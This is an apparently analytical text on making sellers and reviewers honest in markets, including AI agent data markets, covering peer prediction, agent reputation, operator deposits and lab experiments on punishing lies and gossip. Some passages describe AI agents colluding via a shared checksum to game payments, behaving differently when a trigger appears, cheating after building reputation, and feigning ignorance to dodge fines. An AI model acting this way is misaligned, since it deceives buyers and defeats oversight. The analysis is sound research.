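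However, a reviewer with a bad result gains only about 7 cents by being honest, so a seller could easily bribe it. Miller and colleagues note that the operator can multiply all the payments to outweigh a conflict of interest. To beat a $5 bribe, the operator would have to multiply them by more than 70, and the average honest review would then pay about $45. The reviewers could fund each other's payments, but each would then risk losing money on a review.

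Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. If the second reviewer always says "good", the first earns 91 cents by doing the same and 63 cents by saying "bad", whatever its test shows. Two reviewers that always say "good" therefore earn 91 cents each and save the cost of testing, while two honest ones average 62 cents. Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, but pays only 48 cents. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude for higher payments. Multiplying the payments to outbid a bribe increases the gain from colluding by the same factor.

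Other designs remove the reward for always giving the same answer. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes giving high scores to answers that are more common than the raters collectively predicted. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone else will, the answer is no more common than predicted, so it doesn't earn a high score.

Later designs compare reports across several files. For example, the operator could pay each reviewer $1 when both give the same report on the same file, and deduct $1 when their reports on two different files match. Honest reviewers agree 62.5 per cent of the time about the same file and 54.5 per cent about different files, so they earn 8 cents on average. Reviewers that always say "good" agree in both comparisons, so the deduction cancels the payment and they earn nothing.

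Software agents could get around this quite easily. Two colluding reviewers could compute the same checksum for each file (a number derived from its contents) and say "good" whenever it is even. They would always agree about the same file but only half the time about different ones, and would earn 50 cents without testing anything. The operator can catch them by testing some files itself, but that requires the independent information that peer prediction was meant to replace. An owner who runs both reviewers does not have to find a partner willing to collude.

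### One name, many possible agents

The schemes described so far attach a record or a price to a name. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that a record cannot bind a language-model agent, because its model, prompt, memory and tools can each change while its name stays the same. Their title compares such agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, whose legal responsibility courts have long struggled to settle. They say agents lack four properties that reputation depends on: identifiability, predictability, credibility and the capacity for rehabilitation.

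An agent is identifiable if others can tell that it is the one that earned the record. Hu and colleagues argue that a registered name, web address or crypto wallet identifies only a container, while the configuration inside determines how the agent behaves. Someone can also copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and profit from the resemblance. Hu and colleagues suggest tying each name cryptographically to its configuration and resetting the agent's reputation after any change. They admit that it is unclear how small a change should trigger a reset. If each reset meant eight unpaid weeks, an honest seller that updated its prompt every month would never earn anything.

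Predictability means that past conduct indicates future conduct. Companies update their models without notice, and an agent's behaviour can drift even when nobody deliberately changes it. Hu and colleagues also cite research in which models behaved well during evaluation but differently when a trigger appeared, even after safety training. These are good reasons to doubt that an agent's record predicts its conduct, but the record can still deter lying as long as whoever controls the agent wants the later income.

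Hu and colleagues argue that credibility fails because agents can earn a good score without being trustworthy. An agent can complete many small jobs in a few hours and then cheat on a single large one. The opportunist in Sobel's model does the same, but an agent can do it much faster and so can easily replace a ruined reputation. Buyers can protect themselves by weighting each rating by the money at stake, so that a thousand $1 sales count for no more than two $500 ones. Hu and colleagues also worry that high scores will lead people to give agents more important tasks, and will shift blame from operators, whom governments could regulate, to a number that nobody is responsible for.

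A penalty rehabilitates an offender by changing it, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, and its operator can delete any record of the penalty from its memory. An agent told in its prompt that it has been punished may apologise and promise to reform, but any effect ends when the operator clears the prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that none of the usual justifications for punishment applies to the agent itself. Deterrence and reform need a lasting change in the agent, retribution needs an offender that can suffer, and removing an offender is pointless if an identical copy can start within seconds. However, an operator that wants to avoid further penalties can keep the warning in the prompt or replace the model.

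Hu and colleagues also overstate two theoretical results they rely on. Friedman and Resnick found that much cooperation survives when pseudonyms are free, though newcomers are worse off, whereas Hu and colleagues write that cooperation collapses. Cheng and Friedman proved only that no symmetric score can be Sybil-proof, but Hu and colleagues write that no Sybil-proof score of any kind can exist for these agents.

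### Holding the operator responsible

An obvious reply is to attach the record to the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. An operator keeps its name when it changes a model and has income to protect. Hu and colleagues accept that this works today for agents whose operators are easy to identify.

A deposit can make up for a cheap name. Suppose the operator deposits *D* for each seller account, and the market keeps the money if it catches the seller lying. A seller that returns under a new name then loses both *m* and *D*, so honesty pays as long as

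*g* ≤ *w* · *d* · (*m* + *D*).

With *m* = 0.5, a deposit of 9.5 brings the limit back to 1.8. Unlike an entry fee, the deposit goes back to an honest seller who leaves the market. A party that wants a hundred fake sellers also has to put down a hundred deposits.

Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable. They object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation and does nothing about changes in the agent's configuration. But a deposit can still deter lying when the configuration changes, because the operator loses the same money whichever model produced the lie.

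Friedman and Resnick point out that an entry fee works without a central authority, while a deposit requires someone to decide when a player has broken the rules. If checks wrongly flag 5 per cent of true statements, an honest seller with this deposit can expect to lose 0.45 per round, nearly half its income. Wrongful flags also weaken deterrence, as they do with exclusion, and lower the limit to 1.35.

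Operators can be disposable too. If an owner can set up a new company for the equivalent of two rounds' income and buyers trust it at once, the company's record deters only lies that gain up to 0.36. The market would have to trace each company to the people behind it or demand a deposit large enough to deter lying without any record. A deposit that suits small sellers may also be too small to deter a rich seller or a lie about an unusually large contract.

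The reply also weakens when the operator has little control over what its agents say. Hu and colleagues describe long chains of delegation in which the person at the top takes the blame for decisions they barely understand or control. For example, the data seller's agent might hire a cleaning agent, which hires a third agent to look for duplicates. If the third agent lies about its results and the seller's agent repeats the claim in good faith, the seller's operator may lose its deposit. The penalty can still encourage operators to choose suppliers carefully, or to demand deposits from them in turn, but it will do little good if nobody in the chain can tell a careful supplier from a careless one.

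Some agents have no operator. Hu and colleagues cite agents created by other agents, abandoned agents that are still running, and blockchain agents that control their own wallets. A market can take a deposit from such a wallet and use it to compensate a buyer the agent has lied to. Whether losing the deposit deters the agent from lying again depends on how its program responds to such losses, since there may be nobody to change its instructions. The market could refuse agents without a responsible owner, but this would not protect buyers that deal with them elsewhere.

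Legal reform might provide an owner. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal for "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run and humans would own. Such a corporation could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. A buyer could then sue the corporation, although it would need enough assets to pay.

Hu and colleagues would rather monitor agents continuously and stop them before they do harm. In the data market, a monitor could block a seller's agent from calling a file clean if it had not run the duplicate check. This would catch some lies before any buyer paid, and would work even if there were no operator to punish. But a monitor that tracks only the agent's actions cannot check whether the file's labels are right, so a seller could run every required check and still lie about them.

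## Laboratory experiments on punishing lies

People often tell the truth even when it loses them money, although most of the models so far assume that a sender lies whenever lying earns more than honesty. Some people will also give up money to punish a liar. Experimenters have therefore tested whether the threat of a penalty makes senders more honest and whether anyone carries it out. In the experiments below, the penalty comes from the deceived person or from a fixed rule, never from an uninvolved observer.

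These experiments all use some form of the sender-receiver game. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message, which is usually cheap talk. The receiver then makes a choice that determines what both earn. In a common version, the receiver picks one of two actions. One gives the receiver 5 points and the sender 1, the other gives the receiver 1 and the sender 5, and only the sender knows which is which. Players are anonymous and keep changing partners, so nobody can build a reputation.

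If both players care only about their own points, theory predicts that the sender tells the truth half the time and the receiver believes the message half the time. If senders were honest more often, receivers would always believe them, and every sender would then gain by lying. At a truth-telling rate of 50 per cent, the messages in this version carry no information.

### When punishing costs the punisher

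*An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2004; journal version 2007) added a final step to the sender-receiver game, in which the receiver learns whether the message was true and can then reduce both players' earnings to zero. A receiver who cares only about points would never do this, but many people did, mostly after believing a lie. They punished much less often after disbelieving a true message, although the split of points was the same. People who often punished lies also told the truth more often as senders, while the others told it about half the time. Overall, the option to punish did not significantly change truth-telling.

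In a follow-up, *Enjoy the Silence*, Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) let senders say nothing for a fee of 0.1 or 0.5 points. They recruited 240 students at Maastricht University, who each played 50 rounds either with or without punishment. The table shows senders' choices in the last 40 rounds as rounded shares of all their decisions.

| Fee for silence | Could the receiver punish? | Truth | Lie | Silence |
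|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | 46% | 43% | 10% |
| 0.1 | yes | 50% | 27% | 22% |
| 0.5 | no | 48% | 41% | 10% |
| 0.5 | yes | 46% | 36% | 18% |

Among the messages senders sent, the share that were true rose from 52 to 65 per cent with the lower fee and from 54 to 57 per cent with the higher one. But senders also sent fewer messages. Most of the drop in lying came from senders staying silent instead, so truth-telling as a share of all decisions hardly changed.

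Senders had a financial reason to keep quiet. With the lower fee, receivers punished 47 per cent of the lies they had believed, and senders earned an average of 2.64 points by staying silent, compared with 2.28 by lying and 1.73 by telling the truth.

Of the 120 participants who could punish, 40 did so after more than four-fifths of the lies they had believed. With the lower fee, 88 per cent of these punishers' own messages were true, compared with 52 per cent for everyone else. With the higher fee, the figures were 77 and 51 per cent. The punishers also stayed silent about twice as often as the others, which suggests that some wanted neither to lie nor to give the receiver the larger payoff.

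Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl (2011), in *Truth, trust, and sanctions*, asked whether people would choose to play under the threat of punishment. Their 160 participants first played 60 rounds in which the experimenters randomly assigned them to a game with or without punishment. Senders told the truth 58 per cent of the time with punishment and 54 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

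The average combines two different groups. Peeters and colleagues classed 53 participants as "sanctioners", who punished 92 per cent of the lies they had believed. The other 107 punished only 15 per cent. When the sanctioners were senders, they told the truth 64 per cent of the time without punishment and 73 per cent with it. The others told the truth 49 per cent of the time without punishment and 51 per cent with it, about the rate expected by chance.

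In the last 40 rounds, participants could choose which game to play. The sanctioners chose the one with punishment 51 per cent of the time, and the others chose it 20 per cent of the time. Players earned less in that game, an average of 2.42 points a round instead of 3, because punishment destroys points. Over the whole experiment, the sanctioners earned €13.06 on average and the others €13.86. Peeters and colleagues conclude that the sanctioners gave up money to play in a more honest setting.

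The game with punishment also suited liars. When the other participants chose it, they told the truth only 42 per cent of the time. Receivers in that game believed 86 per cent of messages and punished 64 per cent of the lies they had believed. At those rates, a lie earned about 1.7 points on average and the truth about 1.5. A data market that let traders opt in to penalties might therefore attract honest sellers, whose presence would make buyers trusting, and then a few dishonest sellers who profit from that trust.

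### When the evidence may be wrong

Receivers in these experiments always knew whether the sender had lied. Fong and Wang (2023), in *Extreme (and non-extreme) punishments in sender-receiver games with judicial error*, instead gave receivers evidence that was sometimes wrong. Each of 51 senders saw a secret number (1, 3 or 5) and reported a number to one of 51 receivers. The receiver then picked a number from 1 to 5 and earned more the closer it was to the secret number. In most rounds, the sender earned most if the receiver picked 2 above the secret number, which gave the sender a reason to exaggerate.

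The receiver then saw a signal of the secret number. When that number was 3 or 5, the signal was too low 20 per cent of the time in some sessions and 5 per cent in others. A signal that was too low made an honest sender look like an exaggerator. Everyone played 30 rounds without punishment and then 30 with it.

| Penalty | Price to the receiver | Loss to the sender | Signal error | Apparent lies punished |
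|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 points | 18 points | 20% | 25% |
| Strong | 12 points | 54 points | 20% | 12% |
| Extreme | 300 points | nearly everything earned | 20% | 3% |
| Extreme | 300 points | nearly everything earned | 5% | 5% |

Fong and Wang suggest that receivers were reluctant to impose a harsh penalty on someone who might be innocent. The receivers had some reason to worry. If all senders report a true 5, three in four call a 3 a 5, and nobody calls a 1 a 5, then about one in five "5" messages that look false would be true at a 20 per cent error rate, compared with one in sixteen at a 5 per cent error rate. But the lower error rate raised the use of the extreme penalty only from 3 to 5 per cent. Harsher penalties were also much more expensive to impose, so receivers may have avoided them as much to save money as to spare the innocent.

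Penalties deter little lying when receivers rarely impose them. The strong penalty deducted 54 points, slightly more than the 53 a sender could gain by exaggerating. But the punishment rate was 12 per cent, so the expected loss was about 6.5 points. Senders lied in about half of the rounds both before and after punishment became available, and their lies became somewhat larger under the strong penalty. Only the extreme penalty with the more accurate signal reduced lying, by about 7 percentage points.

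Receivers nevertheless became more trusting. They chose exactly the number the sender had reported in 35 per cent of rounds, up from 29 per cent, although that increase could be due to chance. The correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice rose more clearly, from 0.33 to 0.46. Receivers had previously discounted messages too heavily, so trusting them more made their choices more accurate, but what they spent on punishment cancelled the gain. Practice may explain part of the change, since the rounds with punishment always came second.

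Besides weakening deterrence, wrongful punishment might discourage honest senders from telling the truth. Fong and Wang looked for this effect, but receivers punished an honest sender only 14 times. Seven of these senders had a reason to lie in the next round, and six lied, when about five would normally have done so.

### When punishment is severe and free

Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018), in *Punishing liars*, suspected that earlier penalties had failed because they were too mild or cost the punisher too much. In their game, the sender sees three options and recommends one as paying the receiver the most. The receiver, who cannot see the payoffs, accepts or rejects the recommendation. Receivers who accept a lie and later find out can reduce the sender's earnings to €2 at no cost to themselves. Each pair plays only once.

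Every sender chose a message for three situations. An honest recommendation gave the sender €5 if the receiver accepted it. The most profitable lie gave the sender €6 in two situations and €15 in the other, and left the receiver €1 or €10 worse off than the truth would have. The table shows the share of senders who were honest in each situation. The group without punishment had 72 senders, and each of the other groups had 30 to 32.

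| Chance the receiver finds out | Can the receiver punish? | Lie gains €1, harms by €1 | Lie gains €1, harms by €10 | Lie gains €10, harms by €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no | 31% | 38% | 14% |
| 100% | yes | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | yes | 88% | 78% | 66% |
| 25% | yes | 57% | 40% | 23% |
| 10% | yes | 77% | 67% | 27% |

(The last two rows follow from the paper's regression estimates.)

Punishment greatly increased honesty when receivers always found out about lies, and halving the chance of detection to 50 per cent made almost no difference. Senders were much more honest than money alone can explain. Suppose a sender expects the receiver to accept either message and to punish every detected lie. A lie that gains €1 then leaves the sender with 6 − 4*d* euros on average, where *d* is the chance of detection, which is more than the €5 for honesty when *d* is below 25 per cent. A lie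 that gains €10 leaves the sender with 15 − 13*d* euros on average, which is more than €5 when *d* is below about 77 per cent. At 50 per cent detection, lying for the larger gain would have paid €8.50 on average, yet two-thirds of senders were honest.

When lies had a 10 per cent chance of being detected, senders could expect to earn more by lying in all three situations. Most still told the truth when lying would gain them only €1, but not when it would gain them €10. Behnk and colleagues argue that people dread being punished for a lie, apart from the money they would lose, and may also give too much weight to small risks.

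Neither explanation accounts for senders being less honest at 25 per cent detection than at 10 per cent. With 30 senders in each group, the gap in the first situation is only six people, so chance may partly explain it. The small groups also weaken the paper's conclusion that monitoring can be cut considerably without losing much honesty. The fall from 87 to 77 per cent was not statistically significant, but a real decline could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

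Senders also had no opportunity to learn how rarely receivers would punish them. An earlier version of the paper, *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game*, reports that receivers in the groups with 100 and 50 per cent detection had ten chances to punish a lie and took only three, although punishing was free. Sellers who returned to a market every week would soon notice that buyers seldom punish lies.

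That version also summarises an experiment by Church and Kuang (2009), in which receivers could impose a fairly mild fine for dishonest advice. The fine made advice less biased only if the receivers knew from the start that the adviser had a conflict of interest. A data market could create the same condition by requiring reviewing agents to reveal who owns them.

### Pretending not to know

Behnk and colleagues gave senders only messages that named one option as the best, so a sender who wanted to avoid the truth had to tell a lie that the receiver could later expose. Sellers and advisers can usually also say that they don't know. Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017), in *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, tested the effect of a fine for lying when senders can say this.

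The experiment took place in Cologne with 282 participants, half of them advisers and half investors, who each played ten rounds. In each round, investment conditions were good or bad with equal probability, and the adviser had a 60 per cent chance of finding out which. The adviser then sent the investor a message. Investing earned the investor 12 points in good conditions and 3 in bad ones, while not investing earned 6. The adviser earned 11 points if the investor invested and 8 otherwise, whatever the conditions, like a salesperson on commission.

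Advisers who knew that conditions were good had no reason to hide it, and they reported it 99 per cent of the time. The conflict arose when advisers knew that conditions were bad. In two of the four treatments, informed advisers could only call conditions good or bad, while in the other two they could also claim not to know. Uninformed advisers automatically sent the same "don't know" message in every treatment, so investors could not tell pretended ignorance from real ignorance.

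In one treatment of each pair, an adviser who misreported the conditions was fined 1 point if the investor then invested. Advisers were not fined for pretending not to know. Khalmetski and colleagues reasoned that a regulator can check afterwards what the conditions were, but would find it much harder to establish what the adviser knew.

The table shows what advisers said when they knew that conditions were bad.

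| Could an informed adviser claim not to know? | Fine for explicit lies | Truth ("bad") | Explicit lie ("good") | Evasion ("don't know") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 29.7% | 70.3% | not available |
| no | yes | 50.0% | 50.0% | not available |
| yes | no | 25.8% | 62.8% | 11.4% |
| yes | yes | 23.9% | 49.4% | 26.7% |

When participants could not evade, the fine raised truth-telling by 20 percentage points. When they could, it lowered explicit lying by 13 points and raised evasion by 15, and truth-telling did not improve. The fall in explicit lying is statistically weak, but the rise in evasion is clearer.

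Under the fine, advisers lied explicitly about half the time whether or not they could evade, but they told the truth twice as often when evasion was impossible. A regulator that counted only explicit lies would miss this difference.

Evasion also hurts advisers who honestly don't know. When only uninformed advisers could send "don't know", investors invested after 71 to 74 per cent of such messages. Once informed advisers could send it too, the figure fell to 51 per cent without the fine and 39 per cent with it. Investors may have become too suspicious, because with the fine in place, conditions were good in about 42 per cent of the cases where advisers sent "don't know", and investing pays on average whenever that share exceeds one-third. A seller's agent that truthfully says it has not checked a file's labels could lose sales in the same way.

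### Why the fine led to evasion

The advisers who evaded gave up money to avoid telling an outright lie. Under the fine, an explicit lie earned an adviser about 1.85 points on top of the basic 8, compared with about 1.16 for evasion and 0.11 for the truth. Lying earned the most because investors nearly always believed the lie and the fine was small. About four in five of the advisers who evaded expected that calling the conditions good would have earned them more.

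Khalmetski and colleagues explain this with a model in which people dislike lying to different degrees. Let θ measure how much an adviser dislikes it, and suppose that an explicit lie feels as bad as losing θ*X* points and an evasion as bad as losing θ*E*, where *X* is at least as large as *E*. Advisers with a low θ lie outright, and those with a high θ tell the truth. Some of those in between will evade only if

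*X*/*E* > (expected points from an explicit lie) / (expected points from evasion).

Advisers will choose an evasion over an explicit lie only if the lie feels worse by enough to make up for the investors they lose by evading. Without the fine, advisers on average expected 83 per cent of investors to invest after "good" and 41 per cent after "don't know". An explicit lie had an expected value of about 2.50 points and an evasion 1.22, so the lie had to feel a little more than twice as bad. With the fine, the expected values were 1.63 and 1.07, and a lie that felt 1.6 times as bad would have been enough.

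Suppose a lie feels three times as bad, with *X* = 3 and *E* = 1. The limits below ignore the few investors who invest after "bad".

| | Lies outright if θ is | Evades if θ is | Tells the truth if θ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | below 0.64 | 0.64 to 1.22 | above 1.22 |
| Fine | below 0.28 | 0.28 to 1.07 | above 1.07 |

The fine leads many advisers to evade instead of lie, but it leads few evasive advisers to tell the truth. An adviser choosing between "don't know" and "bad" pays no fine either way, so the fine affects that choice only indirectly, by making investors more suspicious of "don't know".

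If an evasion felt as bad as a lie, with both *X* and *E* equal to 1, nobody would evade. The fine would lower the value of θ below which advisers lie from 2.50 to 1.63, and everyone between those values would switch to telling the truth. The fine would then work as well as it did when evasion was impossible.

The model still predicts that a fine will slightly increase truth-telling when people can evade, but the experiment found no increase. Advisers may have underestimated how suspicious investors would become. Investment after "don't know" was 12 percentage points lower with the fine than without it, while advisers' forecasts of it were only 5 points lower.

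Khalmetski and colleagues propose two remedies. A regulator can require advisers to make explicit statements that someone can check later. It can also require them to have enough expertise that they can't credibly claim ignorance. In their model, evasion disappears if investors know that the adviser is always informed. A data market could require every seller to run a duplicate check before listing a file and to state the result, so that no seller could claim not to know about duplicates. A similar rule for labels would be harder to apply, because an honest seller may not know how many are wrong.

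### Senders that may not mind lying

All these experiments used human participants, many of whom disliked lying enough to give up money. With no fine for lying, more than a quarter of Khalmetski and colleagues' advisers told the truth even though it lost them their commission. A language model may or may not have acquired a similar reluctance in training, and one that has may lose it when its instructions put sales first.

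Unlike the advisers in Cologne, an agent with no such reluctance would always call bad conditions good when facing the 1-point fine and the same investors, because that would earn the most. If the fine rose above about 1.75 points, it would switch to "don't know". No fine on explicit lies would make it tell the truth as long as investors kept investing after 39 per cent of "don't know" messages and only 4 per cent of "bad" ones. An agent could learn to evade purely because evasion earns more, whereas people do so partly to spare their conscience.

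A market full of such agents would probably not stay that way. If every adviser that knew conditions were bad claimed ignorance, conditions would be good in only 29 per cent of the cases where an adviser said "don't know". That is below the one-third an investor needs, so a sensible investor would stop investing after that message. Advisers would then earn nothing by sending it, even when it was true.

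The 107 participants in Peeters and colleagues' experiment who rarely punished lies may be the closest human comparison. They told the truth about half the time, whether or not receivers could punish them. If an agent resembled them, penalties that buyers had to pay to impose would do little to make it honest.

Occasional checks may also deter agents less than they deter people. In Behnk and colleagues' experiment, a 10 per cent detection rate kept most senders honest when €1 was at stake, but it would not deter an agent that calculated its expected earnings correctly. A market operator should therefore set penalties high enough to make lying unprofitable at the actual detection rate, rather than rely on fear of punishment.

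AI agents may have an advantage over people if developers can train them to avoid pretended ignorance as strongly as outright lies. In Khalmetski and colleagues' model, a fine would then increase truth-telling without increasing evasion. However, an agent's operator may prefer one that evades, since evasion can bring in sales without risking a fine.

Programs can also punish more reliably than people. Human receivers often let lies pass, even when punishing was free, whereas a platform can deduct a penalty every time a check fails. But automatic penalties remove the hesitation that protects honest senders when the evidence is poor. In Fong and Wang's experiment, receivers left 97 per cent of apparent lies unpunished when the penalty was extreme and the signal was wrong a fifth of the time. Under the assumptions used above, a program that punished every "5" that looked false would take nearly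 everything from an honest sender in about one case in five.

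## Laboratory experiments on gossip, third-party punishment and exclusion

In the sender-receiver games, the penalty for a lie came from the deceived person or from a fixed rule. In a market, a lie also matters to other traders, because they may be the next to hear it. They can warn each other, give up money to fine the liar, or refuse to trade with the liar. Experiments with people have tested how accurate such warnings are and whether outsiders will pay to punish.

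### Are people's reports true?

Participants in gossip experiments mostly report what they saw. *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020) cites several experiments that found this, including those of Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) and Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014). Feinberg and colleagues also found that gossip and ostracism promote cooperation in groups. But many gossip experiments gave participants no reason to lie, so their accuracy is weak evidence that reports would be honest in a data market, where a false one-star rating can win a rival's customers.

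Samu and colleagues recruited 160 people in Budapest, who played in groups of 20 for at least 22 rounds. In each round, everyone played a prisoner's dilemma with each of two randomly chosen partners. Two cooperators earned €4.70 each and two defectors €1.60 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned €7.80 and the cooperator earned nothing.

From the sixth round on, participants also saw the choices in one game between two other people. They could then send a randomly chosen person up to four free messages, each a happy, neutral or sad face about someone in the group. Finally, everyone privately scored everyone else's trustworthiness from 0 to 100, starting from 50, and learned their own average score.

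Participants in half the groups could give everyone 100 points, while those in the other half each had only 950 points to divide among 19 people. The scores also had no effect on earnings in half the groups. In the rest, each point above or below an average of 50 raised or lowered a participant's earnings for the round by €0.06.

| Points to give | Did scores affect earnings? | Cooperation in rounds 1–5 | Cooperation in round 6 |
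|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | no | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| unlimited | yes | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| limited | no | 21.6% | 28.4% |
| limited | yes | 21.1% | 32.9% |

Only the rise in the last row was statistically significant, and cooperation later fell back to its starting level or below in all four conditions. Participants made their choices in round 6 before anyone had sent a message, so they were responding to the prospect of gossip.

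They may then have noticed how little a bad reputation would reduce their earnings. Cooperators scored partners who defected about 28 points lower than partners who cooperated. But earnings depended on the average of 19 scores, so one such score lowered the defector's average by only 1.5 points, which reduced their earnings by about €0.09 a round. Defecting on a cooperator gained them €3.10. If the victim sent a sad face instead of a happy one, the receiver's score for the defector fell by about 14 points. Even then, both scores would have had to stay lower for 22 rounds to cancel the gain.

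The messages were fairly accurate. Participants tended to send happy faces about people who had cooperated and sad ones about people who had defected. But they sent only 52 per cent of the messages they could have sent, even though sending was free. A buyer's agent that must document duplicate records before reporting them has even less reason to do so.

Gossip was less accurate when points were both limited and paid. People with high scores received more happy faces in every condition, but their advantage was smaller in this one. Samu and colleagues interpret this as strategic gossip. If the receiver takes points away from a popular rival, those points become available to others, including the sender.

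Unlimited paid scores, by contrast, were inflated. Participants could raise each other's earnings without giving anything up, and the average score was 68, compared with about 48 across the whole experiment. Cooperators were less likely to send a sad face about someone who had defected on them, and participants relied less on the scores when deciding whether to cooperate.

Participants also judged each other by simpler rules than the leading eight. The scores they gave depended mainly on whether a person had cooperated and on that person's previous score, and little on the reputation of the person's opponent. Someone who refused to cooperate with a known defector therefore lost points, much as under image scoring. Participants in the experiment on gradual reputations did not penalise such refusals, so people may apply the more elaborate rules only when the setting makes them easy to follow.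 In Samu and colleagues' experiment, participants had to keep track of 19 people identified only by number.

### A second opinion

*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) tested two safeguards against a more direct conflict of interest. Each of the 234 participants had five fixed rivals and earned more the further their average score was above the rivals' average. A point was worth ten times as much in the high-stakes groups as in the low-stakes ones. The computer chose whom each message was about, and sometimes chose one of the sender's rivals.

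In some groups, the receiver of a message could ask for a second opinion about the same person. In others, the receiver could send a message back to the sender, as a simple substitute for the reciprocity of a friendship. The remaining groups had neither option.

Senders were harsher about rivals than about other people. Cross-checking removed this bias when stakes were low but not when they were high, which is when it would be most useful in a market. Receivers did not compensate by becoming more sceptical, and bad news lowered a target's score more in the high-stakes groups.

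Cross-checking also had side effects. The two opinions often conflicted, and participants sent fewer happy faces about well-regarded people. Scores averaged 37.5 with cross-checking and 47.9 with neither safeguard. Cooperation averaged 31 per cent with cross-checking, 40 per cent when receivers could reply, and 42 per cent with neither. One reason may be that the second person had not necessarily played with the target recently. A buyer's agent could avoid this problem by asking another buyer of the same file.

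Reputations were useful despite the smears, since people who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation from others in every condition. Yet overall cooperation rose only briefly, from 39 to 52 per cent when gossip began, and had fallen to 30 per cent by the last round. Samu and Takács conclude that a reliable reputation system is not enough to sustain cooperation. Stakes mattered more, as cooperation averaged 44 per cent in the high-stakes groups and 32 per cent in the low-stakes ones. People in the high-stakes groups cooperated more even with partners they distrusted, presumably to protect their own scores.

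Participants in this experiment used 87 per cent of their opportunities to gossip, far more than in the earlier one, perhaps partly because the computer suggested whom to report on. They also took about 4 points off the scores of people who could have sent a message but did not. Odouard and Price's observers also treat silence as a bad report, and here people penalised it even though no rule required them to.

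In both experiments, bad news did more damage when it came from someone the receiver trusted. In the second, receivers disregarded bad news from people with poor reputations. This limits the harm known liars can do, but gives a well-regarded reviewer more power to smear a rival.

### "Someone told me"

A gossip can also lie about where the information came from. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021), 160 students in Valencia played in groups of four. In each round, each student chose how much of 50 points to put into a shared pot. After every ten rounds, the students had five minutes to send messages with fixed wording. Each message began with "I know that" or "Someone told me that", followed by a statement that a named player cooperated or did not.

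The "I know" messages matched the sender's experience in 62 per cent of cases and contradicted it in 22 per cent. In the other 16 per cent, the sender had never played with the person. The "Someone told me" messages matched what the sender had last heard about the person in 56 per cent of cases and contradicted it in 39 per cent. Giardini and colleagues conclude that people tend to attribute their lies to an indirect source, which makes it harder to hold them responsible.

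The difference between direct and indirect messages is smaller than it looks, because a sender who says "I know" about a stranger is also misleading the receiver. If we count those messages too, 38 per cent of direct messages and 44 per cent of indirect ones were untrue. Some of the messages counted as untrue may have been honest differences of opinion, because the researchers classed a player as cooperative if that player gave more than the average of the others in the group, excluding the sender. They got comparable results with a fixed threshold of 25 points.

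A rating platform could remove much of this ambiguity by accepting reports only from agents with a recorded purchase and requiring any agent that repeats a rumour to cite the original message.

### Competing to be chosen

The students in Valencia also had a reason to care what others heard about them, because after the second block, two randomly chosen leaders took turns picking teams for a final, more profitable round. In half the sessions, only the team that contributed more was paid for that round.

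Students contributed more in those sessions, especially as the selection approached. Across both kinds of session, students who contributed 10 points more per round had a share of true messages about 4 percentage points higher. Giardini and colleagues argue that cooperators need accurate gossip so that leaders can identify them, while defectors benefit from confusion. The data support the claim about cooperators better than the claim about defectors, since contributions had no significant overall relation to the share of false messages. Contributions also explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in truthfulness, so it would not be safe to assume that a generous trader in a market is an honest reviewer.

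This kind of selection is milder than ostracism because every student ended up on one of the two teams. An unpopular player risked joining the weaker team but still got to play.

Even so, people seem to use bad records mainly to decide whom to trust. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, participants learned how willing a partner was to cheat other people, and they trusted the partner less the more willing it was. But when a partner cheated them, they were no more likely to punish it if it had a bad record than if it had a good one. They punished 47 per cent of cheating partners in one study and 64 per cent in the other. If traders behave the same way, a bad record will lose a seller customers but won't make a cheated customer more likely to fine it.

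### Do outsiders pay to punish dishonesty?

Most experiments on third-party punishment involve selfishness, and few involve dishonesty. *Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment* (Ohtsubo, Masuda and colleagues, 2010) separated the two. Observers watched a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand over money and a second player decides how much of the total to return. The second player sometimes promised to return a certain amount if given the money, then returned less. The observers could spend some of their own money to reduce the second player's earnings.

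In the first experiment, the second player promised to return half the total but returned less. Observers were willing to spend more to punish this player than to punish one who had divided the money unequally without promising anything.

In the second experiment, the player promised to return more than half of the money but returned exactly half. Of 30 observers, 16 punished this player, while only 1 of 30 punished a player who had split the money equally without making the promise. Since both players divided the money the same way, observers were reacting to the broken promise. However, a broken promise is not always a lie, because the player may have meant it and then changed their mind. Similarly, a data seller that misses a delivery date may have intended to meet it.

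In *Does dishonesty really invite third-party punishment?*, Konishi and Ohtsubo (2015) found that people still punished dishonest players under a stricter experimental design. Critics had suspected that third-party punishment might be a product of how experimenters set up their games. For example, Konishi and Ohtsubo write that what looks like moral punishment of an unfair player may be envy of someone who ended up with more money. They repeated the test for dishonesty because, in an earlier experiment, people stopped punishing unfair players once the researchers had corrected several such problems.

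However, outsiders are less reliable enforcers than victims. In the trust game in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, outsiders punished less often than victims did and spent less on punishment.

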